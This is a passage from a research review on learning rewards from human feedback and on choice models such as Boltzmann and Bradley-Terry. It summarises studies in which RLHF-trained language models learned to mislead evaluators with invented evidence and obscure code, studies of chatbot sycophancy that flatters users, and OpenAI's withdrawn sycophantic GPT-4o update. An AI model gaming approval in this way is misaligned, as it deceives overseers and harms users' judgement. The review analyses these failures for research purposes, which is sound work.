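Lang and colleagues prove that, if no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. The size of the resulting errors depends on how much the views differ. If evaluators trust the screen with the warning 50% of the time but the developer assumes 45%, the estimated value of a hidden error changes from −1 to −0.8. If they trust that screen 85% of the time but the developer assumes 80%, the estimate is −0.1.

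The harder problem is finding out what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events. They instead model people as judging how strongly each of a few features is present, such as the hand grasping the ball. The developer can then attribute the feedback to the behaviour the person thought they saw. Lang and Forré also prove that an approximate belief model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but have not tested this.

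Lang and colleagues also mention the option of combining easy judgements from a partial view with a few more laborious ones from a full view. In the repair example, evaluators who inspected the program itself would prefer an honest report to a hidden error 73% of the time, and their choices would reveal the value of −1 directly.

### Wrong answers that look right

People can see all of an output and still have false beliefs about it. Lang and Forré give the example of someone who reads an entire mathematical proof but lacks the skill to tell whether it is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a policy is optimised for the approval of people in a similar position.

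Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

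| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Evaluators were wrong more than half the time when they judged the model trained with the specialised reward model. Under the definition from Lang's team, the trained models show deceptive inflation relative to the same models before this training.

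The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some incorrect programs still passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after training, so their results are direct evidence that optimisation, and not just the evaluators' weaknesses, caused the problem. The results are weaker evidence about the Boltzmann model, because the programming task did not use a reward model trained on human judgements. The researchers had too few judgements to train one, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own, and it agreed with the evaluators almost as well as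 they agreed with each other.

Both reward models for the question task learned from human judgements. The general one learned from users' comparisons of chatbots on a public website, and the specialised one from people who judged similar answers without a time limit. The result can therefore be explained without assuming that the people who supplied the training data were rushed, although the three-minute limit probably made the final evaluators easier to mislead.

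Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on the true reward. If only correctness matters, the extra training was mostly wasted. If it also matters whether users can recognise a wrong answer, the training made the models worse.

### People prefer to be told they are right

People can also approve of an output because they enjoy it, even when it contains nothing false. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how common sycophancy is in personal advice and how it affects people.

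They first compared 11 widely used language models with human advisers. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, those with the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Those who read an endorsing reply felt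 62% and 43% more in the right, and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends.

Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In one experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

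These experiments are good evidence that approval is biased, because the replies that people rated more highly also left them less willing to repair a relationship. Some of the effect may have come from the disapproving replies, since there was no neutral version. The experiments also measured what people intended to do. The participants were American, and the experiments mostly relied on forum members to judge who was in the wrong.

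Cheng and colleagues do not show that optimising for approval made any chatbot sycophantic. They did not train a model on the participants' ratings, and because they compared finished products, they cannot tell which stage of development made those products so agreeable. They suggest that training for immediate user satisfaction has probably contributed, but testing this requires evidence about the reward and what happens when a policy optimises it.

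### How optimisation amplifies sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) provide a theory of this step in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. Some of the starting policy's responses agree, and others correct the mistake.

The exact solution to KL-penalised training weights each response by exp(learned reward/τ). Training therefore makes agreement with the mistake more common if and only if the average weight is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. Suppose the starting policy agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response scores half a point more than every correcting one. At τ = 0.25, the trained policy agrees 65% of the time. If the starting policy never agreed with the mistake, the trained policy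 would not either.

When optimisation is weak, only average scores matter, so agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses score higher on average. Under harder optimisation, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose correcting responses always score 0.5, while agreeing ones usually score 0 but score 5 one time in 100. Correcting responses have the higher average, so light optimisation (τ = 2) reduces agreement from 20% to 18%. Harder optimisation raises it to 27% at τ = 1 and 95% at τ = 0.5. A developer who tested only light optimisation would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

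Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average scores to the raters. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average these over all such pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the developer has unlimited data, this average equals the gap between the average learned rewards of the two kinds of response. A correct choice model therefore passes the raters' bias to the policy in full. For example, if raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every pair, the gap is 0.41 points in its favour.

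If the choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in learned reward can even have the opposite sign to the raters' average bias. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting responses. The average log odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the agreeing responses an average reward 0.066 points lower than the correcting ones. The signs differ because most of the raters' apparent bias comes from one lopsided comparison, in which they choose an agreeing response over a poor correction 98% of the time. Raters prefer the other correction to both agreeing responses, and no set of rewards can reproduce all of these preferences.

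Misspecification happens to reduce sycophancy in this case. If the labels of the two groups were swapped, the raters would lean towards correction but the learned reward would favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal cannot happen when the raters' bias is large relative to the fitted model's average error. If all the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error can offset about 0.11 of the bias.

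The experiments used three public reward models trained on human comparisons, and factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the chatbot's previous one. For each question, the models scored 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The models favoured correction on most questions, but on roughly 30 to 40% they gave the agreeing responses the higher average score, and so encouraged sycophancy.

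Shapira and colleagues then separated the questions into those where the reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, and ran best-of-n on responses from a different language model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the first set and fell on the second. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The best-of-n result follows partly from the method, because selecting high-scoring responses tends to select whichever kind scores higher. But it shows that a gap measured on one model's responses can predict how another model will change. The size of the original gap is less certain, because Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to agree or to correct and did not control for how these instructions may have changed the tone and length of its responses. They also did not measure the bias of the raters behind the reward models, so the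 link from rater bias to reward rests on the theory.

One remedy that follows from the theory is to subtract a penalty from the learned reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages of exp(learned reward/τ). When every agreeing response scores half a point more, the penalty is half a point. In the example with rare high scores, no penalty is necessary at τ = 2, but a penalty of 2.2 points is necessary at τ = 0.5. To apply the penalty, a developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know when the user was wrong, and a policy might learn to agree in ways the detector missed. Shapira and colleagues did not test their formula in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

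They also conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses. That person may believe a mistake in the prompt and so prefer a response that repeats it. Developers collect such judgements whenever they ask users to rate their own conversations.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

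The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

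This is evidence of harm in a widely used product, but it shows the cause less clearly than the experiments by Wen's team do. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the user ratings. Its account also suggests that the weight of each signal matters, because the main reward had previously limited the effect of any bias towards agreement.

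OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. None of the tests required for release specifically measured sycophancy.

User approval was a poor check for this problem because the bias that distorts the training reward also raises the test score. The same would happen with the agent that repairs programs. If the original evaluators judged the version that hides every failure, its average apparent reward would be 0.8, compared with 0.24 for the version that reports its failures.

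## Tests of the Boltzmann model in gambles, games and robot tasks

When a person's reward is unknown, a strange preference could explain any strange choice. To test the choice model separately, researchers must therefore know the reward or hold it fixed. They can assign points to outcomes, as Ghosal and colleagues did with coloured tiles, or change the set of options without changing what any option is worth. They can then check how well the Boltzmann model predicts people's choices and whether a rival model does better.

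Most rival models keep the exponential formula but change its inputs, such as the value of a gamble or the unit that the person is choosing. A model that predicts people's choices better doesn't necessarily produce a better learned reward. To test whether it does, researchers have to use the model to infer a reward from people's choices, optimise that reward and measure the true reward of the result.

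### Near-identical options

Suppose 60% of commuters drive to work and 40% take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Most drivers would keep driving, and the bus passengers would split between the two colours. But the Boltzmann formula counts the blue bus as a separate option, so the odds become 3 to 2 to 2 and the share of drivers falls to 3/7, or 43%. With buses in ten colours, it would fall to 13%. This is the red-bus/blue-bus problem, a standard objection to Luce's axiom.

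Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people choosing a path behave like these commuters. They recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short paths around it, one on each side. In this group, 47.5% chose the left path. A second group of 37 people saw the same grid with two more paths of the same length on the right. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

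The rival model, called LESS, divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths:

P(path) ∝ exp(β × reward) / density.

To calculate a path's density, the modeller compares it with every available path and adds up the similarity scores. The score is highest when two paths have the same features, such as length or distance from the obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. In this experiment the left path had a density of 1 and each right path had a density of 3, so the three right paths together counted as one option. LESS therefore predicted that 47.5% of choices would be for the left path, and the observed 41% was statistically compatible with that prediction.

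The evidence against the Boltzmann prediction is weaker than the statistically significant difference implies, because the test treated the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it came from only about 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the observed share is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right paths over the other two.

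Errors of this kind can reverse how a learned reward ranks the options. At β = 1, a Boltzmann fit to the first group's choices makes the left path 0.1 points worse than the right one, while a fit to the second group's choices would make it about 0.7 points better than each path on the right. Suppose the true reward for each right-hand path is one point higher than for the left path, and people choose a side before they choose a path. They go left 27% of the time and take each right-hand path 24% of the time. A Boltzmann learner would rank the left path first, and a policy that maximised the learned reward would score one point less on every journey than if it took a right-hand path.

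In simulations, Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations with each model. Each model recovered the reward better from its own demonstrations. They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. The true reward was unknown, so they measured only how much the inferred reward changed when they compared each demonstration with a different random sample of possible movements. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent when inferring the reward from a single demonstration with samples of 100 movements or fewer. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues did not optimise the inferred rewards, so the user studies support LESS as a predictor but don't show that it leads to better behaviour.

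### Gambles

Most people would rather have $100 for certain than an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) use this example in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* to show what the Boltzmann model leaves out. If the reward is the average payout, the model always gives the option with the higher average at least a 50% chance of being chosen. When most people choose the other option, the model fits best with β = 0, which makes both options equally likely.

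The alternative in this case is cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. It first raises each gain to a power between 0 and 1, so a second $100 feels smaller than the first. Losses have their own power and an extra weight. The model then transforms the probabilities, typically making small ones feel larger and large ones smaller. Finally, it averages the transformed outcomes using the transformed probabilities and puts the result into the Boltzmann formula in place of the average reward.

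Kwon and colleagues asked 50 people which of two towers of cups they would build with a robot. The stable tower always earned 20 points. The unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. A large majority chose the stable tower.

Prospect theory can reproduce this even without transforming the probabilities. If the subjective value of a gain is its 0.8th power, the stable tower is worth 11.0 and the unstable one 0.2 × 41.4, or 8.3. At β = 0.5, this predicts that a person chooses the stable tower 79% of the time, while the Boltzmann model with the same β predicts 38%.

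In another online study, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would pay a $500 fine, and if they stopped, they would pay a charge for returning a rental car late. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. Kwon and colleagues varied the time limit and how they described the risk, but stopping remained the more common choice. When the light was 95% likely to turn red, stopping was the right choice and the two models predicted people's choices equally well.

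These studies are good evidence that people can systematically prefer the option with the lower average payoff, but weaker evidence for prospect theory. In the tower study, Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the same proportion of choices they used to score it. Prospect theory has several adjustable parameters, so it could match almost any single proportion. The driving study also did not fully control the reward, because people may dislike running a red light for reasons other than the fine.

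The options in both tasks also had similar average rewards. The two towers differed by only one point on average, so choosing the worse one made little difference. When Kwon and colleagues asked the drivers about options with very different average rewards, the drivers chose the better one 93% of the time, which is consistent with the Boltzmann model.

Better predictions helped a robot that worked beside people. Ten participants each built a tower with two robots in separate trials, one that predicted their next move using prospect theory and one that used the Boltzmann model. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and the Boltzmann robot often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory robot, they finished sooner and the robot's arm moved a shorter distance. The researchers gave both robots the point value of each tower, so the experiment did not test reward learning.

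The example with the 0.8th power suggests what could happen if a robot did have to learn it. A Boltzmann learner that knew β, the value of the stable tower and the risk of collapse would conclude from the 79% that a standing unstable tower is worth about 86 points instead of 105. It would then wrongly choose the stable tower whenever the chance of success was between 19% and 23%, losing at most about four points per tower. This is a loss only if the person's caution is a mistake. If the 21st point matters less to them than the first, the transformed values are closer to their true reward.

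### Habits in a cooking game

People also repeat their earlier choices. The usual Boltzmann model of behaviour over time assigns each sequence of actions a probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward). In this model, once the reward and the current situation are known, a person's earlier actions provide no information about what they will do next. Under the model, then, someone who has walked left around an obstacle ten times is no more likely to go left the next time.

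Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the formula to whole policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × average total reward of the policy).

They also give more initial weight to policies that usually do the same thing in the same situation. Before observing anyone, they train a neural network to generate a wide range of policies in roughly these proportions. As a person acts, the model shifts probability towards policies that would have produced those actions. It predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible.

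As a simplified example, suppose a commuter has taken route A four days in a row, although route B is one point better. At β = 1, the standard model still predicts B for the fifth day with a probability of 73%. Now suppose that each commuter has a usual route and takes it 90% of the time, and that B is the usual route for 73% of commuters. Under these assumptions, after four days on route A, the odds are about 2,400 to 1 that A is this commuter's usual route, so the probability of A on the fifth day is 90%.

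Laidlaw and Dragan tested the two models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used games of about three minutes in three kitchen layouts and gave both models the game's reward. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate recordings of other players, although it started each game without any data on human play.

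The comparison with random guessing exaggerates the Boltzmann model's failure. More than half of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting inactivity. A model given no information about the reward appeared to do almost as well as the policy model. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these actions, the Boltzmann model predicted people better, but the policy model and the imitation network were still ahead. They also set β to 10 for both models, the lowest value at which play still earned a reasonable score, instead of fitting it to the players. Some of the Boltzmann model's errors may therefore come from β being too high.

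Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI partners to play alongside each model of a human. When these partners played with a network that imitated people, those trained with the policy model scored higher in all three kitchens. The experiment did not test whether a reward could be inferred from the players' behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour under a known reward cannot recover an unknown one. This is too strong as a general rule, because Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann learner can still identify the best policies if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A commuter who habitually takes a worse route does not meet the second part of that condition.

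Habits also make a Boltzmann learner overconfident. Suppose the learner knows that one route is better by one point, and starts with even odds on A and B. It treats the four journeys on route A as separate pieces of evidence, which gives odds of about 55 to 1 that A is better. A learner that knew about habits would treat them as little more than one piece of evidence, giving odds of 2.7 to 1. More journeys by the same commuter would make the Boltzmann learner more certain without adding much evidence about the routes. Observing many commuters once each would avoid this error.

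### Judging a path by regret

When people compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, the usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results,

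regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end).

The probability of preferring one clip is then the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

For example, a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The total reward in each clip is −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the robot has wasted two steps and must take two more to undo them. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

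To test this, Knox and colleagues designed a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and each square had small costs or bonuses. Participants learned these values by playing the game, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

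| Model | Average error on new judgements | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 0.69 | 50% |
| Sum of rewards | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The error is the average negative log-probability, and the last column converts it back into a probability. The regret model improved on even odds by nearly twice as much as the usual model, but both left most of the variation in people's judgements unexplained.

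Knox and colleagues also ran a test that the other studies lacked. They hid the true reward from the learner, inferred a reward from people's judgements under each model, calculated the best policy for that reward and measured how much true reward the policy earned. With about 180 judgements or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model usually had a slight advantage. With about 18 to 90 judgements, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

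This is weaker support for the usual model than it appears, because the researchers collected a second round of judgements solely to improve the model's performance. Without that round, its policies did worse than moving at random. The reward was also a weighted sum of a few known features, which gave the optimiser few opportunities to exploit errors.

The usual model has difficulty partly because comparisons between clips of equal length, like comparisons between summaries, cannot determine the additive constant in the reward. The constant does not matter for summaries, but in a game that ends at the goal, adding two points per step changes a reward of −1 per step to +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for ever. Under the regret model, this change would alter people's judgements, so their judgements can be used to rule it out.

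*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the developer fits the usual model. The learned reward would then measure each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the goal example, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. A policy that maximises these scores still goes straight to the goal, so the wrong model need not cause a loss. But if the fit adds more than one point to every step's score, walking back and forth earns a positive total and the policy never finishes. The scores also describe the best route on only one map, so they could mislead a robot after someone blocks the road.

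The choice between these models matters less for finished text. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both clips start from the same point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the only reward is for the quality of the answer. The models can differ on excerpts from an AI agent's unfinished work, because a rater may reasonably care about where each excerpt leaves the agent.

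### Attention to some features but not others

A model with a single β treats people as equally careful about every aspect of a choice. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature its own β instead, because someone teaching a robot to carry a knife might watch the hot stove closely and forget about the person nearby. The log odds of preferring one movement to another are then the sum, over all features, of the feature's β × its weight in the reward × the difference in that feature between the two movements. A feature with a β of 0 has no effect on the predicted preference.

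Uneven attention can reverse a preference. Suppose one movement scores one point higher than another for the stove but two points lower for the person nearby. At β = 1, someone who considers both features chooses it 27% of the time, but this rises to 73% if they overlook the person. No single β could reproduce both rates.

Merker and colleagues use the teacher's demonstrations to work out which features the teacher probably neglected. The robot then discards what it had inferred about those features, asks the teacher to compare movements that differ in them and explains what to look at. In simulations, discarding these inferences improved on a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, discarding the inferences and giving explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the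 reward, and each made the other more effective.

The user study is evidence that researchers can improve the learned reward by changing how people answer, as well as by changing the model of their answers. It does not show that the separate values of β caused the improvement, and it tested how accurately the reward was recovered, not what happens when the reward is optimised.

### Too simple, or a serviceable approximation?

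Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that reinforcement learning needs more realistic models of people. In their view, feedback depends on the person and the context, and it changes over time. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does. A person may also tire, lose interest or learn how the system works, but most models treat people as unchanging.

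Lindner and El-Assady present no new data in their position paper, and they pose 18 research questions without settling how much any of these factors matters. They also criticise an existing benchmark that simulates irrational feedback, because its designers based it neither on human data nor on research into cognitive biases. They accept that simple models make learning tractable and that realistic ones will probably make it harder. Kwon and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own model, whose extra parameters could lead a robot to overfit when it has little data about a person.

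Defenders of the Boltzmann model need not claim that it is literally true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes the Bradley–Terry model as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges the critics but describes the general model as useful in practice.

The Boltzmann model can approximate other choice rules when the reward gap between two options is small. Suppose the chance of choosing A over B depends smoothly on the gap and is one-half when the gap is zero. Near zero, any such curve is close to a straight line, and a suitable β gives the Boltzmann curve the same slope. For example, a rater who follows the formula with β = 1 in 90% of choices and picks at random in the rest is well described near zero by β = 0.9. At a gap of one point, the rater errs 29.2% of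 the time and the approximation predicts 28.9%. At five points, the rater errs 5.6% of the time and the approximation predicts 1.1%.

This argument supports the shape of the curve, but most of these experiments cast doubt on the quantity that goes into it. In the delivery game, two clips with equal rewards could differ greatly in regret, and no value of β would make the usual model predict a preference between them. Changing β also would not account for a person who overlooks a feature or prefers a guaranteed payoff. For these errors, the better defence of the usual model is empirical. It comes mainly from the delivery game, where the model still led to good policies once it had enough suitable data. However, that game used one small grid with a simple reward, and the researchers had chosen some of the comparisons to help the model succeed.

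## Tests of the Boltzmann model in ratings of text

Researchers could assign people a known reward in studies of games and robots, but they can't do this for a helpful answer or a good summary. Tests on text therefore have to look for choices that no reward could explain. Whatever the rewards are, the Bradley–Terry model requires the log odds to sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, and a single reward function to describe everyone whose choices are used to fit it.

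### Agreement between raters

If two raters value the same things and each picks the better response with probability p, they agree in p² + (1 − p)² of cases. At β = 1, that is 61% for a reward gap of one point and 91% for a gap of three. Any agreement rate above 50% therefore fits some reward gap. Low agreement means that choices are noisy or that tastes differ, but it does not refute the model.

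In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people reproduce earlier labels. They had collected 40 million comparisons, mostly of AI-written responses, and a small team of trained annotators labelled some of them under a strict protocol. The annotators checked facts with a search engine and could consult AI systems, but made the final choice themselves. When people relabelled these pairs without AI tools, they matched the original label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

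If two people with the same tastes agree on 76% of pairs, each picks the better response between 76% and 86% of the time. Their accuracy is 76% if they guess on some pairs and never err on the others, and 86% if every pair is equally hard. But the two rounds of labelling used different tools, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues do not say whether the same people took part in both. The figures may therefore reflect differences between people and between tools, as well as each person's inconsistency. The annotators also discarded pairs they could not judge and gave priority to objective, uncontroversial ones, so ordinary raters would probably agree less often.

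Working alone, AI judges matched the original human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three older language models as judges of long answers to questions, and each matched the human choice 68% to 70% of the time. Their dataset has 1.3 million comparisons, but nearly all come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than another and still has a higher score. Different people may have voted on the two comments, and perhaps nobody compared them side by side.

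None of these figures measures how often a rater would repeat their own choice, which matters for the Boltzmann model. Suppose two raters picked at random agree on a pair half the time. The raters may all be guessing, in which case each would also contradict themselves half the time. Or they may be evenly split between two firm, opposite views, in which case each would give the same answer every time. A single reward function describes only the first case.

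### Telling a preference cycle from noise

A rater who picks A over B, B over C and C over A produces a cycle. Boltzmann-rational raters sometimes do this by chance. If three responses are equally good and the rater judges each pair once, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so cycles occur 25% of the time. If A is one point better than B, and B one point better than C, cycles still occur 13% of the time at β = 1. An observed cycle rate therefore has to be compared with the rate expected by chance.

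Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are similar to the chance rates above, but the researchers took the majority of three answers from each judge and used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The cycles are so more likely to be systematic, although the rates alone cannot confirm this. Because the judges were AI models, the rates cannot be used as estimates for human judges.

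A better test estimates the probability of each choice from many repetitions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This holds in any model where the chooser adds independent noise from the same distribution to each option's fixed score and compares the results. The condition is weaker than Bradley–Terry. For example, win rates of 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 80% for A over C satisfy it but violate Bradley–Terry.

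Chawla and colleagues repeatedly asked seven language models to compare every pair in a set of 50 items, using several wordings and both orders. They ranked the items by average win rate and measured how far the results for each group of three fell short of the condition. They then simulated 1,000 datasets of the same size in which a single ordering was correct and larger differences in average win rate produced more lopsided choices. If the real shortfall is larger than almost all the simulated ones, sampling noise is unlikely to explain it.

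For one set of items, the models had to pick the funnier of two jokes. With the wording and order held fixed, the average shortfall typically exceeded the simulated average by about 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Chance could not plausibly explain this difference. The simulations rely on an approximation that works best when the items' scores are not too spread out, so the exact significance levels deserve some caution.

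Raters' combined preferences can form a cycle even if no individual rater is inconsistent. Suppose there are three equally large groups of raters. The first gives responses A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the second gives them 0, 4 and 2, and the third gives them 2, 0 and 4. At β = 1, the raters as a whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 59% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet described this effect in voting.

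Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's choices may similarly combine several consistent orderings. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own rewards and some purely random choices. The mixture predicted unseen pairs better than a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes. On jokes it did little or no better, even though the violations there are real.

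All of these tests concern the preferences of language models. The study's human data come from moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, and the mixture divided those choices into groups of 59%, 26% and 15%. The data pool many people's choices, so the result is evidence that people differ but does not show that any individual has cyclic preferences.

There is even less evidence about people who rate text. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state that human preferences contain cycles because different attributes dominate different comparisons. This is plausible, but it is not a measurement. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe their Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to partly cyclic preferences, but they do not count the cycles.

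A proper test with people would need many judgements of each pair. With the three groups above, about 40 judgements per pair would be needed for the estimated log odds around the loop to sum to twice their standard error. Developers often collect only one judgement per pair. Even in the public collection from which Chawla and colleagues took their jokes, only five people judged each pair.

### Length, style and a confident tone

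Raters can consistently prefer the wrong things. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had language models write more or less assertively and asked people to mark errors in the text. People noticed fewer factual errors when the text was assertive. The researchers also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and offered preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately assertive. A reward model would learn raters' shared trust in confident writing, just as it would learn the bonus that tired raters give to length.

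Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting a Bradley–Terry model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. In a newer measurement, Jahan and colleagues fitted a small model of this kind to a sample of about 5,000 human comparisons, using nine automatic scores for each answer. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41, conciseness 0.17 and factuality only 0.05. If these weights are taken at face value on a five-point scale, an answer with the top score for coherence beats one with the bottom score 91% of the time, other things being equal, compared with 55% for factuality.

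The model predicted 68% of unseen choices, about as many as the AI judges did. Its low weight on factuality may partly reflect errors in the automatic scores, because false claims that the scoring tool misses cannot be used to measure how much people care about them. The positive weight on conciseness is evidence that people do not simply prefer longer text, although the tool measured conciseness by the density of content words rather than by word count.

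The AI judges favoured longer answers more than people did. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. Gemini-2.5 did so in 248 of 432, and Llama-4 in 232 of 431, close to an even split. These counts measure the judges' preference for length only relative to people's, because they depend on how often people chose the longer answer. But a developer who replaces human raters with GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 may add a bias towards length that the people did not have.

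Trained reward models can also strongly favour responses with better style. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested theirs on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs good responses with subtly wrong ones and varies how well each is presented. Their earlier reward model with 8 billion parameters was right 74.2% of the time when the styles matched, but only 49.3% when the wrong response had the better style. Their new model of the same size, built on the same family of language models, was right 95.0% and 86.5% of the time in these two cases.

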